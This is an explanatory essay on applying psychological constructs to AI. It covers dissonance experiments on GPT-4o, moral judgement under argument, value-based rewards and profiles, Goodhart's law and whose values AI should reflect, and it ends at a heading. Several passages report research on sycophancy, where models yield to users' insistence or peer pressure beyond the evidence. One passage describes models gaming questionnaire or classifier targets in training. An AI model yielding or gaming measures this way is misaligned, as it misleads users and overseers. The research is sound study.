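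They also call the effects enormous by human standards, but *d* exaggerates the contrast because repeated runs of one model usually vary less than different people's opinions of a politician. The shift is still considerable in scale points. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that when the model had a choice, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one, and his impact on Russia two points higher.

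About three-quarters of the shift occurred when GPT-4o had no choice, which doesn't fit the textbook account. Lehr and colleagues accept that this is unusual in people. They suggest a second cause, a "context window effect", in which a page of praise for Putin earlier in the conversation makes further praise more likely.

The essays against Putin raise another doubt, because dissonance requires a conflict between an act and an attitude. If GPT-4o already disapproved of Putin, writing a hostile essay created no conflict. Yet its ratings of him still fell, and they fell further when it was given a choice.

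#### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argue in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the earlier text is enough to explain the change in ratings. They repeated the first study three times, and in some runs the user supplied the essay instead of the model. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position regardless of who had written it. Dissonance can't explain that, because nobody has to justify an essay written by someone else.

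They also argue that the context window can't be a rival to other explanations, since everything a model does depends on the text in it. That is true, but it doesn't favour either side. Every change in a person's attitude also involves a change in the brain, and we can still ask whether discomfort caused the change in attitude.

Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but not whether the writer had a choice, so their experiments don't explain the extra third. They explain it instead by noting that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers. This is plausible because the two prompts differed in more than choice. One was a polite request that mentioned what the researchers needed, and the other was a demand. Lehr's team got the same result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so the effect isn't limited to Putin. To rule out wording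 as the cause, they would need to compare many ways of offering a choice with many ways of giving an order, including polite orders.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues present new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. They also reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human, because they had described its behaviour as mimicry from the start.

Another experiment suggests that a model's response to a text can depend on the text's stated author. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models contrary advice after they had answered a question. The models tended to stick to their first answer, but this tendency vanished when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Cummins and colleagues are right that text can influence a model whoever wrote it, but the label "your earlier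 answer" also has an effect of its own, at least on this kind of task. Neither experiment shows whether that effect reflects something like a self or just a learned response to the label.

### What happened when people took the test again

While psychologists were arguing about GPT-4o, the human result it was supposed to match was also in doubt. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 people. They based their procedure on a 1983 study that had found a very large effect of choice (*d* = 2.40) with only ten people in each group.

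The participants were students, and in most laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A second group wrote the same kind of arguments on instruction. A third freely wrote about other university policies. Most of the students had also given their opinion of the rise at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person changed. On a nine-point scale, support rose by

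- 1.00 point in the group with a choice
- 0.97 points in the group without one
- 0.47 points in the group that wrote about something else

Writing the arguments changed attitudes modestly (*d* = 0.31), and having a choice made almost no difference (*d* = 0.02). The students had noticed the choice, since those reminded that they could refuse rated their freedom to do so at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for those told to write.

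Part of Festinger's original theory may still hold. Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as the theory predicts. But discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change in attitude, because among the students who had a choice, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to higher fees. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, self-persuasion. Anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing.

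Defenders of the choice effect reply that the experiment never created a real lack of choice. The students who were told to write rated their freedom at 4.4, near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free the students said they felt instead of their assigned group. Among those who argued for the unpopular policy, only those who reported high freedom had moved towards it.

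That is a reasonable lead, but it loses the main advantage of an experiment, random assignment to groups. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, point out that students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write the essay and also been harder to persuade. Feeling free would then accompany a change of attitude without causing it. They also found nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups had felt even freer, but whose researchers still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

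The older evidence is weak in any case. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 earlier studies, which had a median of 13.5 people per group. None was preregistered, meaning that no researchers had published their analysis plan in advance. A study needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of the 104 had that many. For now, it is sensible to conclude that the effect of choice on people is either much smaller than textbooks suggest or confined to conditions that nobody has identified.

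#### When the model fits the textbook better than people do

GPT-4o therefore showed the choice effect that psychology textbooks describe, and nearly 4,900 people did not. A tester who uses the textbook as the human baseline will count the result as a similarity between GPT-4o and people. A tester who uses the replication will count it as a difference. (Both would find that GPT-4o, like people, moved towards the essay it had written.)

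Most accounts of the classic dissonance experiments present the role of choice as established, so GPT-4o may have been repeating published results, as models may do in the ultimatum game. It may also have learned the effect from ordinary writing, in which people stand by things they chose to do, or responded to some other difference between the prompts. To test the first explanation, researchers could give a model several famous experiments, some that later replicated and some that did not. A model that repeats the literature should reproduce the published findings of both kinds, whereas one that learned from how people behave should mostly reproduce the findings that replicated.

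But models don't automatically reproduce textbook findings on attitude change. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) built simulated people whose decision rules came from three theories, including Festinger's. A minimal version without these rules showed no attitude change in any condition. A tester's result may therefore depend on whether the model answers as itself or plays a person, and on how the tester sets up the role.

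Lehr and colleagues also took their human baseline from published experiments, many of them small and decades old, instead of giving people the same task as GPT-4o.

### Moral judgements under argument and insistence

A model might change a moral judgement because of an argument, because someone insists, or because its answers vary anyway. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tries to separate these causes. A model first judges a dilemma on a seven-point scale. In one condition, the researchers only remind it of that judgement and ask again, which shows how much its answers change without persuasion. In other conditions, it reads an argument that a language model wrote to lead "a thoughtful person" to a chosen point on the scale.

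The same project tested group pressure by telling seven models how many of three others agreed with them. When one of the three agreed with GPT-4o, its odds of switching were 0.014 times as high as when all three disagreed. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, they were 0.149 times as high. If each model switched half the time when all three disagreed, GPT-4o would switch about 1% of the time when one agreed, and Phi-4 about 13%.

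In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found something similar in people. Many agreed with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line, but far fewer did so if even one other person gave the right answer.

Some of this sensitivity is rational, since three people who disagree are stronger evidence against a judgement than two who disagree and one who agrees. By the same reasoning, each further ally should make a model less likely to switch. Phi-4's odds of switching did keep falling as allies were added, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 0.034 with all three on its side. GPT-4o therefore seems to have responded to unanimous opposition rather than to the balance of opinion. It was also less likely to abandon a more extreme judgement.

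Models differ in how much pressure it takes to change their position. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash changed position only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so at 40–50%. Both models were also easier to move in one direction than the other, so testing only one direction would give a misleading idea of how firm they were.

#### Why yielding is hard to remove

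*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews evidence that models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayesian reasoning allows. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that the cause is broader than training on human feedback, which can reward a model for pleasing people. Models shifted towards an answer asserted in the prompt whether or not the user claimed to believe it. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a conflicting claim from an apparently reliable source, models agreed with the source more often, the opposite of what we would expect if they had only learned to please users.

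On this view, a model yields to a user through much the same process by which it accepts a correction. The researchers could weaken sycophancy in open models by removing a tiny set of weights, but they warn that this may make a model less responsive to context in general. A developer who stopped a model from yielding to the insistent manager might find that it also ignored the corrected order records. Evaluators should therefore always test how a model responds to real evidence as well as to insistence, just as Haas and colleagues pair adversarial tests with confirmatory ones.

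#### Arguments, with people for comparison

People also change their moral judgements fairly easily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgement after reading counterarguments written by a language model. The dilemmas included the two best-known trolley cases, in which someone can save several people by diverting a trolley towards one person or by pushing a person off a footbridge. People usually judge these cases very differently, but the study found no corresponding difference in how participants revised their judgements.

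The 30% is a reason not to expect a model to be immovable, but it isn't a target, because a reversal can be a mistake or an improvement, depending on the argument. A fair comparison would give people and models the same dilemmas with a sound argument, a flawed one of equal length and confidence, and a bare repetition of the opposing view. The difference in how often they change their answers after sound and flawed arguments would matter more than the overall rate of change.

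Arguments also differ in what they try to change. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) had one model try to change another's answer to a moral problem. Some persuaders could use only facts and research, while others had to connect their position to values the other model already held, a technique called moral reframing. In the bonus example, the first kind of persuader would show that Ben's teaching doubled his colleague's output. If the other model believed effort should be rewarded, the second kind would argue that teaching is also effort. Either argument could be a good reason to give Ben more.

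Changing a model's opinion may not change what it does afterward. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tried to change agents' opinions and then gave them unrelated work. When GPT-4.1 nano did web research, persuaded and unpersuaded agents behaved similarly on most measures. That is reassuring, since an argument about one subject shouldn't change how an agent researches another. But the result doesn't show whether a model that the manager has talked into equal bonuses would then pay them.

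### How people update or how they ought to

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone receives two pieces of evidence makes no difference. If one halves the odds and the other triples them, a belief held at 70% ends up at about 78% either way:

(70 / 30) × (1 / 2) × 3 = (70 / 30) × 3 × (1 / 2) = 3.5

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on a criminal case. All three gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last instead of first. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o but did not disappear. If developers eliminate it, their models will meet the Bayesian standard and stop resembling people in this respect, which would probably be an improvement.

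For questions of fact, then, the better standard is how people ought to update their beliefs. (A model used to predict how voters will react to a speech is an exception, because it needs to make the voters' mistakes too.) Users' preferences aren't a reliable guide to that standard. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, but trusted those models more and considered them less biased.

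Moral arguments are harder, although Bayesian reasoning still gives some guidance about persuasion. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, a model could argue for any point on the scale on request. When someone can argue equally well for every position, their convincing case for one of them is almost no evidence that it is right. A model given such an argument should respond only to its content, such as a fact or consideration the model had missed. The same applies to the people who reversed their judgements, since the language model would presumably have argued just as fluently for the other side.

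A model has good reason to hold firm against moral arguments, especially when they end in something most people would consider terrible. A clever argument for defrauding pensioners is more likely to contain a hidden mistake than to be right. But a model that treated every moral argument this way could never learn that it had been wrong, and people have sometimes been wrong about morality for centuries before an argument changed their minds.

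Testers can make some progress without deciding which moral view is correct. They could hold two conversations with the same model, using the same facts and considerations in both. In one, the model starts out favouring $700 for Ana and the tester argues for $500. In the other, the model starts out favouring $500 and the tester argues for $700. If the model is weighing reasons, it should end up at about the same amount both times. If it ends up at whatever amount the tester argued for, it is yielding, and if it stays at its starting amount, the arguments are having no effect.

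## Turning psychological concepts into training targets

Once researchers can describe a construct precisely, they can also try to build it into a system. Training needs something a program can compute. In reinforcement learning, this is a reward, a number that indicates how well the system has just done. The system gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Developers can add a construct to the reward, specify a profile of values for the system to express, or infer the values from people's choices.

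### Guilt and envy as part of the reward

An influential early attempt, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), used simple game-playing agents rather than language models. It added Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for inequality to the agents' rewards. In the Cleanup game, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Waste builds up in the water supply and stops apples from growing unless someone cleans it, but cleaning earns no points. Agents rewarded only for the apples they eat themselves tend to leave the cleaning to others, and the whole group earns fewer points.

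Apples arrive at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which older points gradually fade. At each step, an agent's reward is

points just earned − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Suppose three agents have totals of 5, 3 and 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.1, and the leader has just eaten an apple.

- Leader: 1 − 0.1 × (2 + 4) / 2 = 0.7
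- Last agent: 0 − 0.5 × (4 + 2) / 2 = −1.5

The leader can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. The last agent can reduce its envy by giving up one point to fine the leader 50.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning and the group collected far more. Envy didn't help, because fining someone doesn't clean the water. In a second game, Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some nearby. A single envious agent could stop the others from eating too many, though the group lost a great deal to fines. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because guilty agents were easy to exploit.

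The best settings were an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, far from the usual human estimates of 0.6–1.0 and 0.2–0.3. The human estimates can't simply be copied, because a player in the ultimatum game compares outcomes once, while these agents compare them at every step. If 90% of a running total carries over to the next step, one apple adds 1 to the leader's total, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a sum of 10. As long as the leader stays ahead of everyone, guilt subtracts 10β from the apple's reward of 1. With a β of 0.05, the net reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a β of 0.25, it is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the agent does better by not eating.

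In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents given a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether, which made them perfectly equal.

Their main concern was that such agents read one another's rewards directly, which people cannot do. They had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use that prediction to judge how well the others were doing. In their version of Cleanup, groups of purely benevolent agents that saw the true rewards collected the most apples (1,530), but two of the five agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards and future prospects collected about 12% fewer apples, but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Estimating prospects mattered because an agent that has just cleaned looks poor even though apples are about to grow for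 it. But when agents could see only part of the map, the same estimate misled them and their cooperation collapsed.

A penalty for inequality also assumes the agents are alike. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The first-time offender stays silent and gets three years, while the other betrays him and gets five. A penalty based on raw outcomes assigns the guilt to the first-time offender, even though he was the one betrayed, because his sentence is shorter.

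Demir and colleagues instead locate each outcome within that agent's own range:

(outcome − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

The first-time offender could have got zero to three years, so he scores 0. The other could have got five to eight, so he scores 1, and the comparison now shows who exploited whom. In a version of Harvest where half the agents earned 1.5 points per apple and half earned 0.5, ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. With the rescaled comparison and two smaller changes, both groups cooperated.

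Rescaling involves a moral choice, though. A low earner who picks as many apples as a high earner ends up with a third of the points, which counts as fair under the rescaled measure. Someone who thinks the group should compensate for bad luck would disagree.

Researchers have trained language models on similar targets. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) worked out the best moves in a prisoner's dilemma for a selfish player and for a moral one, then trained versions of GPT-4o on those moves. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded models for reasoning within a chosen ethical framework. Training towards utilitarian or duty-based ethics changed their choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, but training towards virtue ethics did not, apparently because the original model already tended towards it.

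### Profiles of values

A value profile lists how strongly the model should express each value, so it can differ from user to user, whereas a reward term gives every user the same system. For example, a manager who cares most about teamwork might set benevolence to +2 and achievement to +1, and get advice that gives Ben more credit for training his colleague.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on profiles of this kind, with levels from −2 ("strongly rejects") to +2 ("strongly values"). It covered 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory. It put the profiles in the prompt instead of training on them, so the results show what already trained models do when prompted.

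To check whether a reply expresses a value at the requested strength, Kim and colleagues first had language models rate texts directly. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Ranking texts against one another reduced this to 29%. The team therefore built a database of about 10,000 texts per value, ordered by many such comparisons and scored from −10 to 10. A judge model places each new reply among five texts from the database, and repeats this three times.

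Models differed greatly in how much prompting changed their answers. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their usual answers, especially when prompted to reject benevolence or universalism. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 changed their answers a lot in both directions. A developer who wants one model to serve people with different values may see Claude's resistance as a failure, but it's reassuring to anyone who wants a model to keep showing concern for others when given a hostile prompt.

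Profiles with several values were harder for models to follow. When Kim and colleagues set five values to different levels, the one at +2 largely determined the result, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, for example, benevolence ended up near neutral. These two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so few people would hold one strongly and oppose the other.

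Kim and colleagues also built profiles of 22 demographic groups from a small share of each group's survey answers, then used the profiles to predict the group's most common answers to other questions. The profiles modestly raised average accuracy in three models, from 51–57% with prompts that only named the group to 56–59%, but accuracy fell for some groups.

### Inferring values from choices

People often can't say how much each value matters to them, but their choices offer clues. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best available. Preference-based reinforcement learning starts from comparisons, in which someone says which of two courses of action is better, and fits a reward that agrees with them. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a version of this.)

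Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both methods, because a choice depends on what a value means in a given setting as well as on how much a person cares about it. Their example is a driver choosing between two routes:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
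| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

The numbers are negative because they represent the time and fuel each route uses, so a number closer to zero is better. The system learns them from comparisons of how much better one route is than another on a given value. For sustainability, the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a preference of 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.8), or about 0.69, in favour of the highway, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

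The system then infers how much weight a particular driver gives to each value. A driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability scores the routes as follows:

- City centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- Highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

This driver takes the slower highway route even though efficiency is their top value. A system that chose a route using only that value would have sent them through the city.

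But a single choice reveals little about a driver's weights. A driver will choose the highway whenever the weight for efficiency is less than 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times the weight for sustainability, so a driver who doesn't care about time at all makes the same choice. More choices between other routes narrow the range of possible weights. The weights also depend on the units, so the same driver would have a much smaller weight for efficiency if the system measured time in minutes instead of hours.

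The method assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means, that people choose rationally, and that a large enough gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another. Someone who takes the city route out of habit will seem to care about speed, just as someone who scrolls out of habit seems to care about entertainment. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their approach on simulated drivers and firefighters who choose by weighted values. That is a sensible first step, but it can't show how well the method works on people, who often don't choose that way.

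#### The value or the surface feature

Even consistent choices can have more than one explanation. Suppose you keep choosing doctors who take time to explain your options, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that you value being informed, or that you like family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates such coincidences on purpose. For example, a model sees examples in which a user always prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. It then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. If it picks the informal agent, it has followed the value rather than the style.

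Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and none reached 50%. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and having them reason in writing first lowered it to 25%, because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

A score of 30% isn't obviously bad, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and some users do care about writing style. People checked the materials but didn't take the test, so there is no human baseline. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, since the researchers had then told the models what to look for. The models did well when they were told which values the options expressed, which suggests that they had trouble recognising the value from the choices.

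The examples were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what models learn from training. But the same ambiguity can arise in training. If raters prefer honest answers, and the honest answers in their sample also tend to be longer, training may produce a model that gives long answers.

### How changing one value affects the others

Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, predicts that a developer can't easily change one value alone. Training a model to care more about security should also make it care more about conformity and tradition, which are next to security on the circle, and less about stimulation and self-direction, which are on the other side.

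*VALUE ALIGNMENT TAX* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measured such side effects with 29,568 combinations of a situation, a value and an action. Four models rated the actions before and after an attempt to change one value. All four received example answers in the prompt, and Qwen3-4B also had further training. One measure divides the change in another value by the gain in the target value. If security is the target and rises by 0.20 while stimulation falls by 0.10, the side effect is −0.5.

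The "tax" instead measures how closely changes in different values are correlated across situations. It combines the squared correlations between all pairs of the ten values into an index, which is 0 if the values change independently.

Versions of a model with similar gains could have different taxes. In one training run meant to reduce Qwen's concern for power, the gain was 0.120 and the tax was 0.126 at step 120. By the last step, the gain had fallen slightly to 0.109, but the tax had risen to 0.158. A developer who measured only the gain would have seen little difference between the two versions.

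Conformity, tradition and security repeatedly had some of the highest taxes. Because these values sit together on the circle, Chen and Shen conclude that the side effects follow the structure of human values. The evidence is suggestive at best. Values far apart on the circle were also strongly linked. Squaring the correlations removes their direction, which is needed to test the theory's main prediction that neighbouring values rise together while opposing values move in opposite directions. The effects are also small. The index was between 0.09 and 0.15 in the main prompting experiments, and for ten values an index of 0.12 implies a typical correlation of about 0.04. This assumes that the index leaves out each value's correlation with itself, since including those would put the index above 1. Chance correlations also push the index above zero.

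"Tax" is also a loaded name for these effects. Chen and Shen count every coordinated change as a drawback because it makes training less precise. But if a model became kinder to the people it deals with and no more concerned about anyone else, its values would be less like ours. A developer who wants a model to have human-like values should expect some of those values to change together, and worry mainly about changes the theory doesn't predict.

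### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The general version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure used as a target can stop being a good measure. If a hospital rewards doctors for short waiting lists, some will shorten the lists by making it harder for patients to join them.

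Training on questionnaire answers carries the same risk. Suppose a model's concern for fairness is 3 out of 5, and a developer trains it until it answers 5 to "It matters to me that people share rewards fairly". In the measurement model for questionnaires, with a loading of 1, two different changes give that answer:

- More concern for fairness: 0 + 1 × 5 = 5
- A higher intercept: 2 + 1 × 3 = 5

A model can probably learn to agree with a certain kind of sentence more easily than it can learn greater concern, which would also have to change how it divides bonuses and handles complaints. Before the training, models' answers might have helped predict how each would divide the money. Once developers have trained them all to answer 5, the answers no longer help because they are all the same.

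Testing models on new questions doesn't solve the problem if the same instrument is used for training and testing. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) trained models to produce answers that a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, would label as consistent with a moral value. It then used the same classifier to label their answers to 5,000 new questions. If the classifier gives too much weight to words such as "respect", the models will learn to use those words and score higher on the test for doing so. Chen and Shen also trained and tested on different situations but used the same kind of rating for both. One of Kim and colleagues' two kinds of prompt includes example texts from the database used to score the replies. The models ranked similarly with the other kind, which is somewhat reassuring.

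#### What separate tests cost

The obvious remedy is to train on one measure and test on another. For instance, a developer could train a model on written dilemmas, then test how it divides money in real tasks. But this requires two valid measures of the same construct, and researchers have struggled to find even one. Ratings of ordinary behaviour are also expensive, and those Contreras collected were not very reliable. If the two measures disagree, the training may have failed, or the measures may capture different things.

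A separate test also has to stay out of the training data, which is easiest if the test is secret. But outside researchers can't check a secret test for problems, such as the pronouns that distorted the measure of sexism in reference letters.

Even a secret test can give inflated scores if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and random error shifts each one's score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring one will score about 3.7 points too high on average. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on a few training runs, then repeating the training eight times from new random starting points and reporting only those results. That is practical for their apple-eating agents, but few developers could train a large language model eight more times.

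Developers can also use several measures at once, since a shortcut that raises one may lower another. Someone then has to decide how much each counts. In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, agents that saw the true rewards scored higher on the total number of apples, while agents that estimated the rewards scored higher on a measure that also accounts for how evenly the apples are shared.

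## Whether an AI's values should match human psychology at all

Developers who combine several measures have to decide how much each one counts, and that depends on what they want the finished model to be like. Much of the research on psychological tests assumes that it should be like us. The reasoning behind that assumption has three premises:

1. Psychological constructs capture what people value.
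2. A model's score on a test of such a construct means what a person's score means.
3. An AI system whose values match people's is the one we should want.

Developers should train a model until its scores match people's if three premises hold: the constructs capture what people value, the tests measure the same constructs in models as in people, and we should want a machine to have a faithful copy of our values. The second premise often fails, because hardly any test has shown measurement invariance between people and models. Better tests might fix that, but they wouldn't help if the first or third premise is false.

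### Values, habits and mistakes

Psychologists study how people judge and choose, including the mistakes they make. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) lists several systematic mistakes, including framing effects, where wording changes a judgement. Staff who hear that Ben will get $400 less than Ana may call the split less fair than staff who hear that Ana will get $400 more than Ben. Anyone who saw both sentences together would probably want to judge them alike. A model trained to reproduce the staff's ratings would copy this inconsistency along with their concern for fairness.

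It is hard to remove such mistakes from the data, because choices alone don't show which of them are mistakes. Researchers often assume that people tend to pick the option they value more, with some randomness:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*r* × (value of A − value of B)))

Here *r* measures how reliably someone picks the better option. Suppose a person chooses cake over fruit on 73% of days. If *r* is 1, they value cake more by one unit. If *r* is −1, they tend to pick the worse option, so they value fruit more by one unit. In both cases, *r* times the difference in value (cake minus fruit) is 1, and the formula gives 73%. The second reading sounds absurd as a general account of people, though it fits a smoker who wants to quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule it out. Researchers therefore have to make their own assumptions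 about which choices are mistakes.

Value questionnaires avoid part of this problem because they ask people which goals they endorse. Someone who eats cake can still answer that health matters more. But psychologists disagree about which constructs to include, such as purity, and a textbook finding can turn out to be weak, as the effect of choice did in cognitive dissonance experiments.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a reaction is a mistake. In the trolley dilemmas, most people would divert the trolley to save five but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge. Experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene suggest that direct physical force is part of the reason. Some philosophers think force makes no moral difference, in which case the reaction is a bias. Others think pushing the man is worse because his death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is only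 a side effect. Psychologists can measure how much force and intention affect people's judgements, but these measurements don't show how much those factors should affect them.

### From what people value to what is right

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even if researchers could filter every bias out of a study of people's values, the result wouldn't tell us how an AI system should act, because we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem. A study could describe people's values accurately even if those values were wrong.

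People's judgments can be wrong because they have got used to having too little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities often come to expect few. If Ana's employer has underpaid women for years, she may sincerely rate $400 as a fair share for finishing 70 of the 100 orders. A model that matches her rating will help the employer keep underpaying her.

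Some researchers hope to avoid choosing moral principles by having a system learn from examples of good conduct. Gabriel replies that they would still make a moral choice when selecting the examples. They would have to pick the moral expert the system learns from or, if it learns from the behaviour of millions of people, decide whether to include the cruel ones.

The is-ought objection shows only that the argument for matching human psychology needs a moral premise as well as psychological findings. Gabriel suggests some candidates. Shared moral beliefs help people solve collective problems and keep relationships stable, so it may be prudent for AI systems to respect them even if there are no moral facts. Respecting a community's morality would also rule out many malicious goals. These are good reasons for AI systems to match the standards people hold one another to, but they give no reason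 to copy other traits that a psychological test measures, such as our fondness for status or our habit of excusing our friends.

### Whose values count

A model that always gives Ana $600 can match the average and still agree with nobody, and Russo and colleagues found that models do worst at reproducing human judgements where people disagree. Voting doesn't always settle such disagreements either. Suppose that three equally large groups of employees rank three ways of dividing a bonus:

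| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | By output | Equally | By need |
| Warehouse | Equally | By need | By output |
| Support | By need | By output | Equally |

Two of the three groups prefer output to equality, two prefer equality to need, and two prefer need to output. Whichever rule the model follows, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century, and Gabriel notes that economists later proved more general results. Every method of combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable.

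A developer could add up how much each person values an outcome instead. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, a planner who respects unanimous preferences has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

total = weight 1 × person 1's value + weight 2 × person 2's value + …

If Ana rates the $700 split 8 and an equal split 5, while Ben rates them 2 and 6, the equal split wins 11 to 10 when their ratings have equal weight. If Ana's ratings count double, the $700 split wins 18 to 16. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and it assumes that Ana's 8 and Ben's 6 are on the same scale.

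Equal weights can also be unfair when a decision affects some people far more than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a model trained on their pooled judgements will learn to produce it. They suggest giving more weight to the people it would hurt, who also tend to know more about the harm. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems, and their rules differed from those that developers had written. Li warns that consultation puts the work on the communities, and that communities with the best facilities for such discussions may end up with the best-aligned systems.

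Choosing a human baseline is partly a moral decision. Most of the people in the study of third-party punishment were young and Chinese, so a developer who trained a model to match them would be applying their idea of deserved punishment to people of other ages and countries. Profession matters too. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with both laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases in which following a rule conflicts with doing justice. If the two groups disagree, a tester has to decide whose answer a model should match, and a larger sample can't settle that.

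### Principles that people with different values can accept

Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to look for the true moral theory and program it into AI. Even if someone found it, other reasonable people would remain unconvinced, so the developer would be imposing a morality on them. He instead asks how people who disagree could fairly choose principles for AI, and considers three approaches from political philosophy and economics.

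The philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which one person may support because she believes life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things, such as violence, and would not help a model decide how to divide a bonus. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Ethical codes for AI have a similar weakness. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but gave them different meanings. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South and Central America had contributed little.

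A second approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing rules for a payroll assistant without knowing whether they will be Ana, Ben or the manager. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and some human control, and perhaps rules that favour whoever is worst off. Rawls used the veil to defend that priority, but Harsanyi used much the same device to defend counting everyone equally, mainly because he assumed that people behind it would be willing to gamble.

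The third approach is to combine people's actual views. Gabriel is doubtful about doing this continuously and automatically, because of the problems with sums and rankings. He describes a democratic alternative in which people discuss the principles and vote on them. Employees could then hear why the warehouse staff care about need and change their minds before they vote, though the votes could still produce cycles.

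A model that followed principles chosen in any of these ways might have a value profile that no human has. For instance, it might give no weight to its own status. On Gabriel's view, having such a profile wouldn't count against the model.

### Norms for a role

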